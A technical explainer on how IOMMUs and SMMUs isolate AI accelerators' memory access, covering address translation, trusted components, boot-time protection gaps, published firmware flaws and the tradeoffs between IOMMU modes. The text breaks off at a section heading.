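# IOMMU and SMMU Misconfiguration in AI Accelerator Isolation, and How Far the Trusted Computing Base Can Shrink

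## How an accelerator reaches memory and what has to be trusted

An input/output memory management unit (IOMMU) is hardware that sits between a computer's devices and its main memory. It translates the addresses that devices use and blocks any access that its tables do not allow. Intel's version is called VT-d, AMD's is called AMD-Vi, and on Arm systems it is called a system memory management unit (SMMU). Processors have long had a similar unit that keeps programs out of each other's memory, and the IOMMU applies the same idea to network cards, storage controllers, and AI accelerators such as graphics processors (GPUs).

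The IOMMU enforces whatever tables software gives it, even if they are wrong. Firmware has to report that the IOMMU exists, and the operating system or the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) has to fill in the tables and switch the unit on. If any of them makes a mistake, a server can have a working IOMMU and no isolation. AI servers are a hard case because cloud providers put customers who do not trust each other on accelerators in the same machine, and those accelerators read and write its memory on their own.

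### Direct memory access

Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device read or write main memory without the processor handling each transfer. The processor describes the job, then does other work while the device moves the data over PCI Express (PCIe), the bus that connects cards to a server. Costa, Martins and Pinto (2025), in *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention*, call accelerators independent bus masters, meaning they start memory transactions themselves.

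AI work depends on DMA because it moves so much data. A server typically reads a model's weights (the numbers that training produced) from storage into main memory, and the accelerator copies them from there into its own memory. Inputs and results travel the same way. When a model does not fit on the accelerator, the traffic continues for as long as the model runs. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, studied language models of this kind, whose GPUs write activations (intermediate results) and key-value data (the stored record of the text so far) to host memory while they generate an answer. Programs for Nvidia's CUDA platform commonly use pinned memory for such transfers, which means that the operating system keeps the pages in one place while the device works on them. Pinning does not change which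 pages a device is allowed to access.

The same main memory holds the host's kernel (the core of the operating system), other tenants' prompts and outputs, and the weights of other customers' models on their way to an accelerator. Without an IOMMU, the address that a device sends is a physical address, and the memory controller simply serves it. According to *GPUBreach* (2026), an attacker who controls a GPU can reach all of the host's memory without an IOMMU, but only the buffers that the driver mapped for the GPU with one. Reading memory exposes weights and tenant data. Writing is worse, since anyone who can change the kernel's memory can take over the machine. Intel also lists ordinary bugs among the reasons to use an IOMMU, such as a driver that gives its device the wrong address and so corrupts the operating system.

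### One access, step by step

A device's request specifies the kind of access (a read, a write or a combined read-and-write), an address, a size and an identifier. On PCIe the identifier is the requester ID, a 16-bit number with eight bits for the bus, five for the device and three for the function. A function is a separately addressable part of a card. An accelerator that supports sharing can present several functions, and a hypervisor can give each one to a different virtual machine.

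Arm's equivalent is the stream ID. *Learn the Architecture* (2023), Arm's programmer's guide to the SMMU, requires the low 16 bits of a PCIe device's stream ID to equal its requester ID. Further bits can distinguish between several PCIe hierarchies. An accelerator on the same chip as the processor has no requester ID to copy, so the chip's designer assigns its stream ID.

The identifier selects a table entry. In legacy mode, the simpler of Intel VT-d's two translating modes, the bus number picks one of 256 entries in a root table. That entry points to a context table for the bus, where the device and function numbers together pick one of 256 entries. The context entry assigns the device to a domain, meaning an isolated environment with its own share of physical memory, and points to the domain's page tables. An SMMU uses the stream ID to index a stream table, where each 64-byte entry holds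 the configuration for one stream.

Some devices work for several programs at once, and their requests can contain a second number, which PCIe calls the process address space identifier (PASID) and Arm calls the substream ID. This number selects one of the device's several sets of page tables. *Data Structures*, from the specification for the open RISC-V architecture, gives the example of a GPU, where this lets each user process use its own virtual addresses.

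The hardware then walks the page table, reading a chain of entries in main memory until it reaches the entry for the page itself. It uses a different slice of the address to find each entry and checks permissions along the way. In legacy mode, a read or write is allowed only if every entry in the chain permits that type of access. A request can therefore fail because the address has no valid translation or because the permissions do not allow the access.

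### A worked translation

Suppose an accelerator at bus 59, device 0, function 0 writes to the address 0x80A07123 (0x marks a base-16 number, and the addresses here are invented). Its context entry points to page tables with four levels. Each table fills 4 KB and has 512 eight-byte entries, so nine bits of the address select an entry. The four levels use 36 bits, and another 12 bits give the position inside a 4 KB page, for a total of 48 bits.

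| Address bits | What they select | Value in 0x80A07123 |
|---|---|---|
| 47–39 | Entry in the top table (PML4 table) | 0 |
| 38–30 | Entry in the page-directory-pointer table | 2 |
| 29–21 | Entry in the page directory | 5 |
| 20–12 | Entry in the page table | 7 |
| 11–0 | Byte within the page | 0x123 |

The IOMMU reads entry 0 of the top table, which holds the address of the second table. Entry 2 of the second table holds the address of the third, and entry 5 of the third holds the address of the fourth. Entry 7 of the fourth and last table holds the start of a page in physical memory, say 0x14C3D2000. All four entries permit writes, so the IOMMU adds the last 12 bits of the original address to the start of the page and sends the write to 0x14C3D2123.

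The accelerator then writes to 0x80A08123, 4,096 bytes past the previous address. The first three lookups give the same results as before. The last one reads entry 8, which grants neither read nor write access because the operating system has never mapped anything there. The walk ends without a physical address, so the IOMMU aborts the write.

The configuration determines how a refused access is reported to the device and the operating system. An SMMU normally reports an abort to the device, and it also writes a record to an event queue in memory if software has turned recording on. Arm allows some implementations to offer a setting that returns zeros for refused reads and ignores refused writes, without reporting an error to the device. When the event queue is full, the SMMU discards further records of aborted accesses. An empty log is therefore weak evidence that a device has stayed within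 its bounds. Arm also defines a third option, in which the access waits while software repairs the mapping, but forbids it for PCIe devices because the wait risks timeouts and deadlock.

The IOMMU needs both the address and the identifier to translate a request. In Intel's illustration, two devices both use the address 0x4000, and the IOMMU sends one to physical address 0x3000 and the other to 0x6000. If the identifier is wrong, every step that follows is wrong too. Permissions apply to whole pages, so a device with a right to one byte of a 4 KB page has a right to all 4,096. VT-d also supports pages of 2 MB and 1 GB, for which the walk stops one or two levels earlier.

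### The accelerator's own unit, and Arm's two stages

A GPU has its own memory management unit (MMU), which is easy to confuse with the IOMMU. Programs on the GPU use GPU virtual addresses, which the MMU translates into either locations in the GPU's own memory or addresses on the host. Only requests for host addresses leave the card, and the IOMMU then translates those addresses a second time. In its documentation on GPU isolation under Windows, Microsoft therefore requires that any system memory mapped in the GPU's MMU also be mapped in the IOMMU.

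The GPU's memory management unit (MMU) keeps programs on the GPU apart from each other, but it is part of the device, so it cannot protect the host once an attacker controls the device. The IOMMU is on the host's side of the bus and takes its tables from host memory. It is not involved when the accelerator reads its own memory. Once the weights are on the card, two tenants who share it therefore depend on the GPU's MMU and firmware to keep them apart, even if the IOMMU is configured correctly.

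Arm's SMMU can translate addresses in two stages to support virtualization. Stage 1 turns a virtual address into an intermediate physical address, which a virtual machine treats as physical memory. Stage 2 turns the intermediate address into a real physical one. Arm expects the guest operating system to manage the stage 1 tables for its devices, and the hypervisor to manage the stream table and the stage 2 tables. A guest can use stage 1 to keep a device out of the guest kernel's memory. A mistake in the stage 1 tables harms only the guest, because the SMMU applies stage 2 to every address that stage 1 produces and to its own reads of the stage 1 tables.

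The stage number in use on a real machine does not reliably show whether a device is assigned to a virtual machine. In Linux 6.4, the version the guide describes, the kernel used stage 1 by default even for such assignments. This is logically a stage 2 job, but the resulting mappings are the same.

Intel calls the same arrangement nested translation. With four levels at each stage, a single access can take 24 table reads, because each of the four first-stage entries requires four second-stage reads plus its own, and the final address requires four more. The IOMMU therefore keeps recent results in a cache, the IOTLB. Even so, Costa and colleagues found on an Arm development board that competition between devices for the SMMU slowed small DMA transfers by a factor of up to 1.79. Such slowdowns are a continuing reason to use passthrough mode, in which device addresses are used directly as physical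 addresses and the operating system's mappings no longer confine the device.

### The trusted computing base and the fail-safe default

The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for a security property to hold. The property here is that a device reaches only the memory granted to it. A driver, for example, is "trusted" if its failure would break this property, however well or badly it is written.

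A fail-safe default denies access when the configuration is missing or wrong. It changes the effect of a mistake but does not shorten the list of trusted parts. If an administrator forgets a step, the device does not work, and somebody soon reports the problem. Without the default, the device would work normally while memory was left open to it, so the mistake could go unnoticed.

The RISC-V IOMMU has a mode called Off, which rejects every transaction from every device, and a mode called Bare, which passes each address through unchanged and so protects nothing. Both names suggest that the IOMMU is not in use. When translation is in use, the design favours denying access. The hardware rejects a request whose device entry is not marked valid, and the specification lists 22 inconsistencies that make an entry count as misconfigured.

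Arm's SMMU is less strict at start-up. While disabled, it passes transactions through with their addresses unchanged unless software has configured it to abort them. In Arm's start-up sequence, the operating system first marks every stream table entry invalid so that leftover bits in memory cannot be mistaken for a real entry. Software can also decide whether a device runs without protection. On Windows, Microsoft gives driver developers a setting that lets a GPU start even if its IOMMU protection fails to start. When active, the protection feature also blocks a secure virtual machine from starting if the GPU's driver does not support the IOMMU, and the developer setting cannot override this.

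### Where an error opens the boundary

Isolation depends on the processor and the IOMMU hardware working correctly, and a server's owner cannot remove that dependence. An error in any one of seven other parts can also break isolation.

- Boot firmware runs before the operating system and supplies the tables that describe the hardware. On Intel machines these list every IOMMU. On Arm machines they give the operating system each device's stream ID. If the tables leave out an IOMMU, the operating system will not set it up, and a wrong stream ID can give one device the permissions of another.
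- The operating system's IOMMU code writes the page tables. After it removes a permission it also has to clear the IOMMU's caches, because until then the hardware may go on enforcing the old permission.
- The hypervisor decides which virtual machine gets which device and writes the tables that confine it. A wrong entry here opens one tenant's memory to another tenant's device.
- The device driver chooses what to map and for how long. Microsoft warns that if a driver releases memory before it removes the mapping, Windows may already have reused those pages for something else. The driver also has to process what the device writes. The attack in *GPUBreach* gained full control of the host with the IOMMU on, because the driver relied on data in buffers that the GPU was allowed to change.
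- Accelerator firmware looks after the separation of tenants inside the device, and the device attaches the PASID or substream ID to its requests. The IOMMU cannot tell whether the device chose the right program's number. Firmware matters even more under Address Translation Services (ATS), a PCIe feature that lets a device cache translations and send addresses it says are already translated.
- Switch settings, above all Access Control Services (ACS), decide whether traffic between two devices has to pass through the IOMMU. If it can go straight from one device to the other, the IOMMU has no chance to refuse it.
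- The on-chip interconnect carries requests from each device to the IOMMU, together with the root port, where PCIe meets the processor. Arm leaves it to the chip's designer how the hardware forms a stream ID. Two devices that end up with the same one also end up with the same permissions, and Linux's driver for current SMMUs does not support that case at all.

The list is long for a single property, and much of it is software that changes with every update. The parts also come from different suppliers, so the server's manufacturer, the operating system's developers and the accelerator's vendor can each undo the others' correct work.

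### Four adversaries

Which of these parts must work depends on who is attacking. A hostile tenant rents a virtual machine with an accelerator and can run anything in it, including a driver the tenant wrote. Arm treats such a machine as untrusted, so nobody else's safety depends on the driver inside it. The hypervisor's page tables limit which addresses the tenant can reach, but they don't prevent leaks through timing. Song and colleagues showed that a tenant on one GPU could infer the length of a language model's answers on another GPU purely from delays in its own memory reads, even with the IOMMU translating normally. Changing the page tables' permissions would not have stopped this leak, but putting the tenants on separate memory controllers nearly eliminated the signal.

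An attacker who has compromised an accelerator controls what it sends, and its firmware and internal memory unit can no longer be relied on for protection. The host driver, which a hostile tenant may never interact with, becomes one of the most exposed parts of the system.

When the host operator is hostile, the people and software that write the IOMMU's tables are the attackers. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) examines Nvidia's confidential computing for GPUs and assumes an adversary who may control the boot firmware and the host operating system. Confidential virtual machines, which hardware protects from the host's hypervisor and operator, exist for this situation. Encrypting their memory and guarding it against access from the processor is not enough. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology for such machines, a hypervisor could otherwise direct a device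 at a guest's private page and have it read or write the page. AMD's IOMMU therefore checks a record of who owns each page, in addition to its translation tables. The guest's own software must also be trusted more, because the confidential virtual machine has full privileges to configure the GPU. These protections do not guarantee availability, since an operator can always switch the machine off.

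The last adversary plugs in a device. Arm says isolation is particularly important for devices on external connections. Such a device resembles a compromised accelerator, except that it may be active from power-on, before any operating system has filled in the IOMMU's tables, and nobody has vetted its hardware. That hardware writes its own request headers, including the requester ID, so the ports above it must reject any ID that does not belong on that connection. Otherwise, the IOMMU will apply another device's permissions.

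| Adversary | What the adversary controls | Parts that must be trusted | Parts that need no trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile tenant | A virtual machine, the driver in it and the work its accelerator does | Boot firmware and its tables, the host's IOMMU code, the hypervisor, switch settings, the interconnect; accelerator firmware as well if tenants share the device, at once or in turn | The tenant's own operating system and driver |
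| Compromised accelerator | Everything the device sends | Boot firmware and its tables, the host's IOMMU code, any hypervisor, the host's driver for the device, switch settings, the interconnect | Accelerator firmware and the accelerator's own memory management unit |
| Hostile host operator | The host operating system and hypervisor, possibly the boot firmware | The processor and its security firmware, the IOMMU's ownership check, the interconnect, all software inside the confidential virtual machine, and the accelerator's hardware and firmware, which work on the tenant's decrypted data | Boot firmware, the host operating system, the hypervisor, switch settings |
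| Physically inserted device | A device of the adversary's choosing, possibly from power-on | Boot firmware and its tables, the host's IOMMU code, any hypervisor, any driver that the operating system loads for the device, switch and port settings, the interconnect | The inserted device and its firmware |

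## Keeping memory closed to devices from power-on to operating system

When a server powers on, its devices have power before the tables that the IOMMU enforces exist. If a device sends a memory request during this period, the outcome depends first on the IOMMU's design, then on the boot firmware, and finally on how the operating system takes over.

### The start-up sequence

1. Reset returns the processor, the IOMMU and the devices to their starting values. Translation is off.
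2. The boot firmware gets main memory working, finds the PCIe devices and gives them bus numbers. On most servers it follows UEFI, a standard for the software that runs before the operating system. It starts the devices it needs to load that system, usually a storage controller or a network card, and writes the tables that describe the hardware.
3. At hand-over, the operating system's loader calls a UEFI function named ExitBootServices. The firmware's drivers stop, and the operating system owns the machine.
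4. The operating system reads the firmware's tables, finds the IOMMUs and builds its own page tables. On Intel machines it then gives each IOMMU the address of its root table, clears the unit's caches and turns translation on.

PCIe can block memory requests from devices without the IOMMU. Each device has a Bus Master Enable setting, which is off after reset, and the device is not allowed to send memory requests until software turns it on. A hostile device can ignore its own setting, but the root ports and switch ports above it have the same setting, and a port with it turned off rejects memory requests from everything below. Firmware has to turn the setting on in the ports that lead to its boot devices. An accelerator is normally not needed to load the operating system, so the setting can stay off in its port for longer, provided that no boot device shares that port.

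### What the hardware does while translation is off

A disabled SMMU refuses requests only if a setting called the abort bit is on. Arm's SMMUv3 specification lets the chip's designer choose the bit's value at reset, and notes that choosing 1 denies requests by default. A chip that resets the bit to 0 also complies with the specification. Devices that belong to Arm's Secure state, a separate protected part of the system, have their own abort bit, so setting one bit does not block the devices controlled by the other. Software can also set the bit after reset. Trusted Firmware-A, open-source code that many Arm systems run before UEFI, includes a routine for this.

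RISC-V also lets designers choose whether the IOMMU comes out of reset in Off mode, which blocks device access to memory, or in Bare mode, which allows it.

Intel's VT-d starts with translation off, which lets DMA through. Firmware can block DMA in several ways, but all of them require code to run first. One is to set up a pair of protected memory regions, where the unit blocks DMA from every device without consulting any tables. Newer versions of the specification add an abort-DMA mode that blocks all requests, also without tables. AMD's unit also passes requests through until software enables it. To block them, firmware must enable the unit with a device table that grants no access.

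Once translation is on, IOMMUs differ in how they handle a device whose table entry has not been filled in. Intel, Arm and RISC-V units block the access. AMD's unit lets the device's addresses through untranslated if the entry is not marked valid, so a table full of zeros leaves every device unconfined. Linux prevents this by marking every entry valid, with no permissions, before it switches the unit on.

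| IOMMU | While translation is off | Refusing DMA at reset | A blank entry once translation is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm SMMUv3 | Passes through, or aborts if the abort bit is set | Optional, the chip designer decides | Refuses |
| RISC-V | Off mode refuses, Bare mode passes through | Optional, the chip designer decides | Refuses |
| Intel VT-d | Passes through, except in protected memory regions that firmware has set up | Not available until firmware acts | Refuses |
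| AMD-Vi | Passes through | Not available until firmware acts | Passes through |

None of the four specifications requires the hardware to be fail-safe at reset. Arm and RISC-V permit fail-safe chips, but compliance with the specification does not establish that a particular chip is fail-safe, so a buyer has to check. On Intel and AMD machines, the protection begins only when firmware starts it.

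The default is permissive because firmware has to read the operating system from a disk or a network, and the controllers involved use DMA. If the IOMMU blocked all DMA at reset, as a fail-safe default should, firmware without a working IOMMU driver could not start the machine, so old firmware would not work on new chips.

### Protection before hand-over, and the gap that follows

Intel's white paper on DMA protection in UEFI firmware describes two steps for protecting memory before the operating system boots. Very early firmware has too little memory to build page tables, so it uses the protected memory regions, one below 4 GB and one above. It keeps its code and data inside them and leaves a small buffer outside for devices. Once main memory is fully available, the firmware builds page tables and turns translation on. From then on, a firmware driver maps a buffer for its device before each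 transfer and removes the mapping afterwards.

Firmware usually turns IOMMU protection off at ExitBootServices, when it hands control to the operating system, because firmware cannot determine whether that system supports IOMMUs. If the IOMMU stayed on, an older system's devices would stop working, because their requests would refer to addresses that nobody had mapped. Microsoft's requirements for PC makers require firmware to return the IOMMU to its power-on state, which on Intel hardware lets all device requests through. This gap in protection lasts until the operating system has built its own tables, and by then the kernel is already in memory.

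In *Bypassing IOMMU Protection against I/O Attacks*, Morgan, Alata, Nicomette and colleagues (2016) exploited this gap on an Intel machine running Linux. They used a programmable PCIe card to alter the IOMMU's configuration tables in main memory before the operating system switched the IOMMU on, while the tables were still unprotected.

Linux's SMMUv3 and Intel IOMMU drivers take over from the firmware differently. If the SMMUv3 driver finds the unit already on, it sets the abort bit before resetting the unit, so device requests fail during the reset. The Intel driver turns translation off before setting it up again, which briefly reopens memory to devices even if the firmware had left it closed. It makes an exception for a kernel that starts after a crash to save the contents of memory, since devices may still be carrying out transfers that the old kernel set up.

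Since version 5.6, released in 2020, Linux has offered another way to close the gap. Just before ExitBootServices, its start-up code can turn off Bus Master Enable on all PCI bridges, including root ports. Devices below them then cannot reach memory until the kernel has configured the IOMMU and turned the setting back on. The option is off by default because some hardware fails when it loses access abruptly, and the kernel's documentation advises testing it first. Microsoft asks for firmware to do something similar for root ports whose devices do not need DMA between hand-over and when their drivers start.

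### Firmware that reported protection it had not enabled

All of this assumes that the firmware does what its settings indicate. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, documented an exception in *Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards* (VU#382314, 2025). Nick Peterson and Mohamed Al-Sharifi of the games company Riot Games found the problem.

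On the affected boards, the option to enable the IOMMU during boot was selected in the firmware's setup menu. The table that the firmware passed to the operating system also included the flag signaling that DMA protection is meant to be used. But as CERT/CC explains in its entries for the individual flaws, the firmware had set up no IOMMU page tables, and translation was not running before ExitBootServices. The firmware evidently did not check the flag against the state of the hardware.

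An attacker able to attach a PCIe device could therefore read and write any physical memory before the operating system's defences loaded. CERT/CC describes the result as a complete bypass of the operating system's DMA protection. Code that the attacker put into memory during this period would already be there even if the operating system later configured the IOMMU perfectly.

Four motherboard makers had the flaw, and each received its own CVE number, the public identifier for a security flaw.

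| Vendor | Identifier | What the vendor published in the note |
|---|---|---|
| ASRock | CVE-2025-14304 | No statement |
| ASUS | CVE-2025-11901 | Affects boards with 13 Intel chipsets, among them Z490, Z790 and W790; owners must install an update and change a setting |
| Gigabyte | CVE-2025-14302 | Updates for boards based on Intel 600, 700 and 800 and AMD 600, 800 and TRX50 platforms; severity 6.8 out of 10 |
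| MSI | CVE-2025-14303 | No statement |

The CVE descriptions mention only boards with Intel chipsets, although Gigabyte's list of updates includes AMD platforms. AMD stated that it was not affected. The note also lists Intel, Supermicro and three suppliers of firmware code (American Megatrends, Insyde and Phoenix) as not affected. American Megatrends said that the problem lay outside its code, which suggests that it came from the board makers' own work.

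Supermicro, which builds many AI servers, told CERT/CC that its firmware was not affected by the ASUS and Gigabyte flaws. The note lists its status for the other two flaws as unknown. The remaining 14 of the 24 entries, including Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Lenovo, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are listed as unknown for all four flaws. An unknown status means only that CERT/CC had no answer to publish, so the note gives little information about whether data-centre servers are affected. The boards it names are mostly for desktop PCs, though W790 and TRX50 are workstation platforms that can hold several accelerator cards.

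A firmware update fixes the flaw by correcting the order of IOMMU initialisation and enforcing protection throughout boot. CERT/CC notified the four makers on 14 August 2025 and published the note on 17 December, when updates were still coming out on different schedules. Owners of ASUS boards also have to set the firmware's IOMMU DMA protection option to "Enable with Full Protection".

Gigabyte's medium severity score reflects the need for physical access, and few people can insert a card into a data-centre server. That requirement is less reassuring for accelerators than for desktop PCs, because an accelerator with compromised firmware is already in the slot and the missing protection would have confined it. CERT/CC did not test such a case, but it points out that virtualised and cloud systems depend on the IOMMU for isolation, and it treats correct firmware configuration as important beyond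 the boards in the note. The practical lesson is to check the hardware's actual state instead of its reported state, which *Checking that the isolation is in force* covers.

### Tables that tell the operating system what exists

The misleading flag was one field in the tables that describe the IOMMUs to the operating system. The table is called DMAR on Intel systems, IVRS on AMD and IORT on Arm. Intel's table gives the location of each IOMMU's control registers and the devices behind it. The operating system uses this information to determine where to write its settings and which IOMMU confines each device.

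The DMAR table can also list reserved memory regions, which a device was using before hand-over and must keep using. The operating system maps these regions for the device, so firmware in effect grants access on the operating system's behalf. If a region is too large, the device can also reach the excess memory, even though the IOMMU is on and appears to be working normally.

Linux warns of a firmware bug if the table places an IOMMU at address zero, or if reading the registers at the stated address returns only ones, which typically means nothing is there. It also checks that the firmware's memory map marks each reserved region as reserved. These checks can expose a bad record, but a missing record is harder to detect because the operating system has no second list to compare the table with.

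Early research on malformed tables examined Intel's Trusted Execution Technology (TXT), which was meant to start a hypervisor in a known state even if the machine's boot firmware was untrusted. TXT relied on SINIT, a small module signed by Intel that checked the platform and protected the new hypervisor from DMA. *Another Way to Circumvent Intel Trusted Execution Technology* (Wojtczuk, Rutkowska and Tereshkin, 2009) showed that an error in SINIT could leave VT-d misconfigured, so that the hypervisor loaded without the intended protection. Two years later, *Attacking Intel TXT via SINIT Code Execution Hijacking* (Wojtczuk and Rutkowska) reported that SINIT did not properly check the size of the DMAR table before copying it, so a malformed table could let an attacker take control of the module.

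Intel issued corrected modules in both cases. The missing size check is an ordinary programming error, but it occurred where SINIT reads a table from a source it was not supposed to trust. TXT had been designed to remove the boot firmware from the trusted computing base, but the firmware remained in it because SINIT still needed that table. Any later design that claims to exclude the firmware has to show where its list of devices and IOMMUs comes from and whether the code that reads the list treats it as possibly hostile.

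### How far to trust the boot firmware

The firmware in VU#382314 was wrong, but a flaw made public in October 2026 shows that an attacker may also be able to run code inside firmware. The flaw, CVE-2026-97631, is in EDK II, the open-source project that, according to Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026), underpins most server firmware. EDK II's maintainers rated the flaw 9.5 out of 10.

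The error is in the code that loads an operating system over the network, a routine step when a company sets up many servers at once. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) explains that an attacker who can reach a machine while it boots this way needs no password to run code on it before the operating system loads. The attacker must know which firmware build the machine uses, or the machine crashes. In the laboratory, Google's researchers made a machine start an unsigned operating system while Secure Boot, the UEFI feature meant to prevent this, was still enabled.

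The attacker's code runs with the boot firmware's privileges, which makes this attack relevant here even though neither Google nor Anthropic presented it as an attack on the IOMMU. The firmware turns on early DMA protection, sets the flag that reports it, and writes the tables that the operating system relies on, so the attacker's code can interfere with any of these. Early DMA protection does not help against such an attack, because the harmful data arrives in a buffer that the network card is allowed to fill, and the error occurs when the processor handles that data.

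The flaw's history also suggests that this code gets little attention. The faulty calculation dates from April 2008. The networking package that contains it had lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023, and in January 2024 researchers had disclosed nine other flaws in the package's code for IPv6 (the newer version of the internet protocol). Google and Anthropic each found the new flaw with AI models in 2026, independently and months apart. A corrected version of EDK II exists, but each manufacturer has to build it into the firmware for each model, and Anthropic expects the fix could take months to reach deployed machines. Until then, an operator can reduce the risk by turning off network boot where nobody uses it and keeping untrusted machines off the network that servers boot from.

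Paradigm Shift's *Introducing usbliter8* (2026) describes a flaw in Apple's A12 and A13 chips that combines a fault in the USB controller with a configuration error in the boot ROM, the read-only code that runs first. The boot ROM left the USB controller's IOMMU in bypass mode, so the controller's stray writes could reach the boot ROM's working memory. From the A14 onwards, the boot ROM appears to configure the IOMMU correctly, and the same attack fails. No update can fix the boot ROM in the older chips, so Paradigm Shift recommends moving to newer hardware. Permanent code in servers can't be patched either, which gives designers reason to keep it small and to choose reset values that are safe even if the code contains an error.

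### Choices for the defender

Refusing DMA by default at reset is the strongest measure because it works without any code having run. Only the chip's designer can provide it, and of the four architectures, only Arm and RISC-V define it. Buyers of Arm or RISC-V servers can ask for the reset value in writing, and for confirmation that no later firmware stage undoes it before the operating system is ready.

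On Intel and AMD machines, the equivalent is firmware that enables protection as early as possible, before it starts any device that can use DMA. The server's manufacturer has to implement this, and the owner has to turn the option on, install updates and verify the result. The same firmware may also have to lock the settings of the on-chip interconnect, which is part of *Adding hardware ownership tags as a second check*.

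Keeping devices from starting DMA suits AI servers best because an accelerator, unlike a boot disk, does not need memory access until the operating system has configured the IOMMU and loaded a driver. Host firmware can leave Bus Master Enable off at the accelerators' ports, and Linux's option can turn it off again when the firmware hands over control. The port enforces the setting, so it holds even if the accelerator's firmware is malicious. The measure still depends on the host firmware behaving correctly. Servers with PCIe switches also need care, because a boot device below the same root port as the accelerators requires that port to allow DMA.

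Measuring the firmware addresses the remaining dependence. During start-up, each stage computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the next stage before running it and stores the result in a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that prevents later software from rewriting its records. A remote system can then compare the hashes with those of approved firmware and refuse to send model weights to a server whose hashes do not match. The industry standard for these records also defines an entry for firmware that supports DMA protection but has it switched off.

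Measurement would catch altered firmware or a version that still has the EDK II flaw, but it would do less against the other failures above. Firmware that wrongly treats its protection as active, as in VU#382314, does not record that the protection is off, and its hash matches the manufacturer's official release. An attacker who takes over running firmware does not change the hash that an earlier stage already stored. A matching measurement identifies the code that started, so its value depends on someone having tested that exact version on that exact board and found the IOMMU on.

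## Choosing the IOMMU mode and peer-to-peer settings on an AI server

Even after the operating system takes control of the IOMMU, an administrator can still choose settings that remove most of its protection. The IOMMU mode determines how much host memory a device can reach. A separate group of settings determines whether devices can send data directly to each other without passing through the IOMMU. AI clusters often use the weaker option for both, and hardware vendors recommend this in several of their guides to fast networking.

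### What a device can reach in each mode

Suppose a server has 2 TB of memory and the driver has mapped 64 MB of buffers for a GPU. The eight-GPU H200 server in NVIDIA's *Appendix* on virtual machine hosts has 2,015 GB of memory, so 2 TB is realistic.

In translated mode, the GPU can reach only those 64 MB of the server's 2 TB of memory. In passthrough mode, it can reach all 2 TB, including the kernel and every tenant's data. According to AMD's *Input-Output Memory Management Unit (IOMMU)*, the whole platform then shares one address space for memory and device registers, so the GPU may also be able to write to other devices' registers.

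Turning the IOMMU off exposes the same 2 TB and also removes interrupt remapping, which passthrough mode keeps. A device raises an interrupt by writing a short message to a special address, and interrupt remapping lets the IOMMU check these messages and deliver them on servers with many cores. With passthrough mode, the hypervisor can still confine a device it assigns to a virtual machine, because the mode applies only to devices the host itself uses. Linux can set the mode separately for small groups of devices, so a host can confine its accelerators and leave its other devices in passthrough mode.

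| Mode | Host memory the GPU can reach | Interrupt remapping on Intel and AMD | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | The 64 MB that the driver mapped | Available | Page table walks, plus work to create and remove mappings |
| Passthrough | All 2 TB | Available | Little |
| Off | All 2 TB | Not available | None |

The term "passthrough" is confusing because it also refers to device assignment, which requires translation to be on. NVIDIA's virtual machine instructions use the term in this sense.

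An assigned device usually has much more than 64 MB of memory mapped, because the hypervisor cannot predict which pages the guest will use for DMA and so normally maps all of the guest's memory. NVIDIA's example virtual machine has 1,800 GB, all of which its GPUs can reach. The IOMMU protects the host's remaining 215 GB or so, but it does not protect the guest from its own GPUs unless the guest also manages a first stage of translation.

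### What translation costs

Translation takes time because the hardware has to walk page tables and software has to create mappings, remove them and clear the IOTLB. Linux can postpone clearing the IOTLB to save time, and *Withdrawing a device's access on time* describes the consequences.

In March 2026, Liu, Xu and colleagues measured the IOMMU's overhead with a real accelerator in *End-to-End Implementation of IOMMU-Based DMA Isolation*. At Waseda University, they connected NVDLA, an open accelerator design from NVIDIA, to a RISC-V processor and IOMMU. The whole system ran on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can configure to implement a new design. They ran two image-recognition networks with the IOMMU off and then with it translating addresses, and excluded the first run of each so that the measurements used warm caches.

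| Network | IOMMU off | Translated mode | Added time | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (small) | 3,052 ms | 4,324 ms | 1,272 ms | 41.7% |
| ResNet50 (larger) | 80,324 ms | 81,165 ms | 841 ms | 1.05% |

LeNet, the smaller network, lost more time than ResNet50 in both absolute and percentage terms, so the slowdown did not grow with the amount of computation. Liu and colleagues attribute LeNet's slowdown to its frequent short transfers and the repeated creation and removal of its buffers. ResNet50 spends most of its time computing, which hides the time spent on address translation.

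Neither percentage applies directly to a data-centre GPU. The FPGA ran at 100 MHz, and its IOTLB had four entries, each for a 4 KB page, so it could hold translations for 16 KB at a time. The experiment also used only one accelerator, so it could not show the slowdown from competing devices that Costa and colleagues measured. Larger pages would help if the operating system can find suitable blocks of memory. Mapping 64 MB takes 16,384 translations with 4 KB pages but only 32 with 2 MB pages.

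Translated mode is also harder to operate. Liu and colleagues deliberately left out mappings, removed write permission, assigned the wrong domain and reused withdrawn translations. The IOMMU blocked and reported the access each time, but users saw only that the accelerator timed out or aborted its work. In passthrough mode, the missing mapping would have caused no visible problem, so an administrator under pressure to get a cluster running can easily blame the IOMMU.

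### Why clusters want a direct path

Training a large model across many servers requires GPUs to exchange results constantly. NVIDIA's GPUDirect RDMA lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly instead of copying the data through host memory. The card and the GPU often share a PCIe switch, so data can pass between them without leaving it.

If the switch redirects the traffic, the data travels up to the root complex (the part of the processor that connects to PCIe), through the IOMMU, and back down the same link. This adds delay and takes bandwidth from other transfers on that link. GPUs in the same server usually avoid this because they exchange data over separate links such as NVIDIA's NVLink or AMD's XGMI. Those links bypass the PCIe switches and the IOMMU, so an operator who puts different tenants on linked GPUs has to partition the links separately.

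Translation can force the detour even if the switch is set to allow direct traffic. A switch routes each request by comparing its address with the address ranges of the devices below. In translated mode, the network card may have an address for the GPU's memory that only the IOMMU can translate, so the switch finds no match and sends the request upwards. In passthrough mode, the card uses the real address, which the switch can match to the GPU.

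### Access Control Services and device groups

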